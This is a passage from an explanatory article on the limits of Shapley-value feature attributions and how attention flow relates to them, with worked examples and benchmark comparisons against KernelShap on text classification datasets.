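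Even here, a value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores an input. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes an admissions model that scores applicants by g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. The model admits applicants who score above zero. A woman applying to the department with d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there would score 2 and be admitted. Yet if both variables average zero in the data, her gender raises her score by 1 when added before department and lowers it by 1 when added after, so its Shapley value is zero.

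### The payoff decides what the values mean

Shapley values are unique only for a given payoff function. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) calls the choice of this function "the critical question". Sundararajan and Najmi argue that so many different payoff functions are in use that the uniqueness result is "meaningless" for explaining models.

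They point out that an explanation involves two functions, the model f and the payoff v, and that the Shapley properties hold for v. Suppose a model computes y² and ignores x, and the only example in the data with x = 5 also has y = 5. One popular payoff is the model's average output over the examples that match the known features. Knowing either x or y then identifies this example and raises the average output from about 2.5 to 25. Each feature therefore gets 11.25 of the credit, although the model never uses x. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes, where seven of the ten features received credit without influencing the prediction.

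In that example, v at least consists of averages of the model's outputs. Attention flow's payoff doesn't use the outputs, so it can change even when the model's function stays the same. Suppose eight heads give "cabinets" an average weight of 0.1, and we add a ninth that puts all its attention on "cabinets" but has an output projection of zero. The ninth head adds nothing to the layer's output, but it doubles the average weight on "cabinets" to 0.2, which can change the flow scores.

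Sundararajan and Najmi raise a similar objection to Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer. If a network computes x₁x₂x₃ by first multiplying x₁ and x₂, and the inputs change from 0 to 1, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the three inputs get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Baseline Shapley, applied to the whole function, gives each input 1/3 in either case.

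A payoff computed by running the model still depends on what replaces the missing features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Replacing the missing features with values that fit the known ones can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, as in the y² example. Choosing the values independently of the known features avoids this, but it tests the model on combinations that may never occur in real data.

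They also show that, under the first approach, adding a redundant feature can change the other features' shares. Suppose feature A alone raises a prediction by 30, B alone by 20 and both together by 40, which gives Shapley values of 25 and 15. If the model also receives a copy of B, A's value falls to 23.3, and B and its copy get 8.3 each. The predictions on real data can be the same with and without the copy.

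Shapley explanations also depend on which model output is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability) and its final decision. The three explanations could differ in which feature was most important and even in whether a feature's effect was positive or negative.

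The earlier film review illustrates the difference. Suppose a blank review has a 50% probability of being positive. Adding "wonderful" raises that probability to 80%, adding "superb" raises it to 70%, and adding both raises it to 90%.

| Payoff | "wonderful" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 25 points | 15 points |
| Increase in log-odds | 1.37 | 0.83 |
| Decision to label the review positive above 75% | 1 | 0 |

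"Superb" affects the probability but never changes the decision, so it is a null player in the last game. All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same model and input.

### What the equivalence is good for

Efficiency means that the scores in single-run flow add up to the total flow, so one can report each token's share without counting any flow twice.

In an additive game, symmetry only guarantees that tokens with equal scores have equal Shapley values. A user is more likely to want equal scores for two tokens with identical connections. The barrier guarantees this because swapping the two tokens leaves the problem unchanged, and the problem has only one solution. Per-token flow also guarantees it, because the two runs are equivalent. Both guarantees follow from how the scores are computed, whether or not we call them Shapley values.

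A unique flow also makes the scores reproducible with any accurate solver, as long as the barrier settings are the same.

Computing exact Shapley values takes much less computation than running a model on every coalition, because in an additive game each player adds the same amount to every coalition, and that amount is known once the flow is found. Less restrictive assumptions can also keep the computation small. If players interact only in pairs, a player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins last, so 1,026 payoffs are enough to compute all the values for 512 tokens. *ESENSC* (2026) proposes a polynomial-time method that matches the Shapley value exactly in such games. A transformer's output will usually involve interactions among more than two tokens, so the result would often be only an approximation, but the payoff could still come from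 the model.

The best argument for an additive payoff is that its Shapley values are easy to interpret. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar and colleagues explain that each player then contributes the same amount whoever else is present. In other games, Shapley values can hide differences between models. For instance, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both equal 3 when every input is 1, and under a common payoff all the inputs have a Shapley value of 1 in both models. But raising x₂ by 1 adds 1 to the first output and 2 to the second. Kumar and colleagues propose a measure, the Shapley residual, that is zero for every player exactly when the game is additive, so a large residual indicates interactions.

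The residuals for attention flow are zero only because its payoff is defined as a sum. They would still be zero if the model relied entirely on a combination such as "not" and "cute". Finding that a payoff based on the model's output was additive, by contrast, would be a discovery about the model. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their attention-based game. They describe the Shapley values from one version as "merely a scaled version of the original values", and say the approach assumes that attention carries most of the information relevant to the output.

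### Comparisons with Shapley values from the model's output

Neely and colleagues report low rank correlations between attention flow and model-based Shapley methods, which give little sign that they measure the same thing, despite the equivalence. However, the two Shapley-based methods in their comparison also disagreed with each other on film reviews.

The masking benchmark by Azarkhalili and Libbrecht instead compares how well the methods find tokens that matter to the prediction. It includes KernelShap (a model-based Shapley method) and their barrier version of plain attention flow. The table shows the results of masking the highest-ranked tokens, where higher AOPC and lower accuracy are better.

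| Dataset | AOPC: flow | AOPC: KernelShap | Accuracy: flow | Accuracy: KernelShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.371 | 0.382 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| IMDB | 0.313 | 0.367 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Yelp | 0.398 | 0.385 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Amazon | 0.388 | 0.374 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AG News | 0.352 | 0.351 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Neither flow nor KernelShap is consistently better. When the lowest-ranked tokens are masked first, KernelShap has the better AOPC on all four datasets where flow has a usable result, though the difference on SST-2 is only 0.002. KernelShap only estimates Shapley values, and its estimates become less reliable on long texts unless the model is run many more times, so performing as well as KernelShap doesn't show that flow performs as well as the exact Shapley values.

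Similar masking results don't show that two methods give similar scores. A more direct test would be to compute exact Shapley values on short sentences. A ten-token sentence has 1,024 coalitions, so 1,024 runs of BERT would be enough to compare flow's ranking with the exact Shapley ranking.
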